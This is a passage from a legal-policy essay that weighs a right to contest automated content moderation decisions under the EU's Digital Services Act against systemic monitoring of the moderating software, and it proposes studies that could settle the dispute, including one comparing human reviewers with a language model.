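Recent American proposals relied mostly on checking AI systems in advance and governing them as a whole. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Kaminski and Urban also argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Dietrich mentions an earlier proposal by Kaminski to combine individual rights with systemic oversight, but only in a footnote.

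A right to contest a decision requires less of the platform than a right to a human decision. The platform can still let software act first, and it owes an answer only to people who object. This fits well with the Strasbourg case law, which mostly concerns reasons, replies and review. It also avoids much of Huq's criticism, because the user doesn't have to claim that humans are more accurate.

Monitoring and human review of individual decisions also each catch errors that the other misses. The DSA contains both, so Europeans who defend monitoring alone are arguing for less protection than users have now.

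The combination doesn't remove the conflict over how to use the reviewer's spare hour. A company with a fixed budget may pay for its complaints desk by testing its filters less, and then more people will have grounds to complain. The law can limit this by setting a minimum for both complaint handling and testing, so that a platform can't neglect one because it does the other well.

### What would change either side's mind

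A judgment from the EU's Court of Justice on Article 20(6) of the DSA would settle whether a person has to decide each complaint. A ruling that users can invoke freedom of expression directly against a platform would matter more. It would make monitoring without individual review very hard to defend in law, though Dietrich could still defend it morally. If the Court instead held that a platform respects that right by running a well-tested system whose errors are few and evenly spread, a user's claim to a human decision would lose most of its legal force outside the complaint procedure.

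Defenders of monitoring alone say that it corrects biased errors, so they should reconsider if the same users keep losing harmless posts after a platform has retrained its software. Researchers could test this by following a few thousand accounts for two years and counting how often each one loses a harmless post.

Those who insist on a human decision should want a different experiment. A platform could randomly assign complaints to trained staff or a language model, give each the thread and the author's explanation, and have an independent panel judge the decisions without knowing which were made by the model. If the model did better, the case for a human would have to rest on dignity or accountability. Dignity may not always be a reason to prefer a human. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and some people may prefer to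 explain an embarrassing post to a machine.
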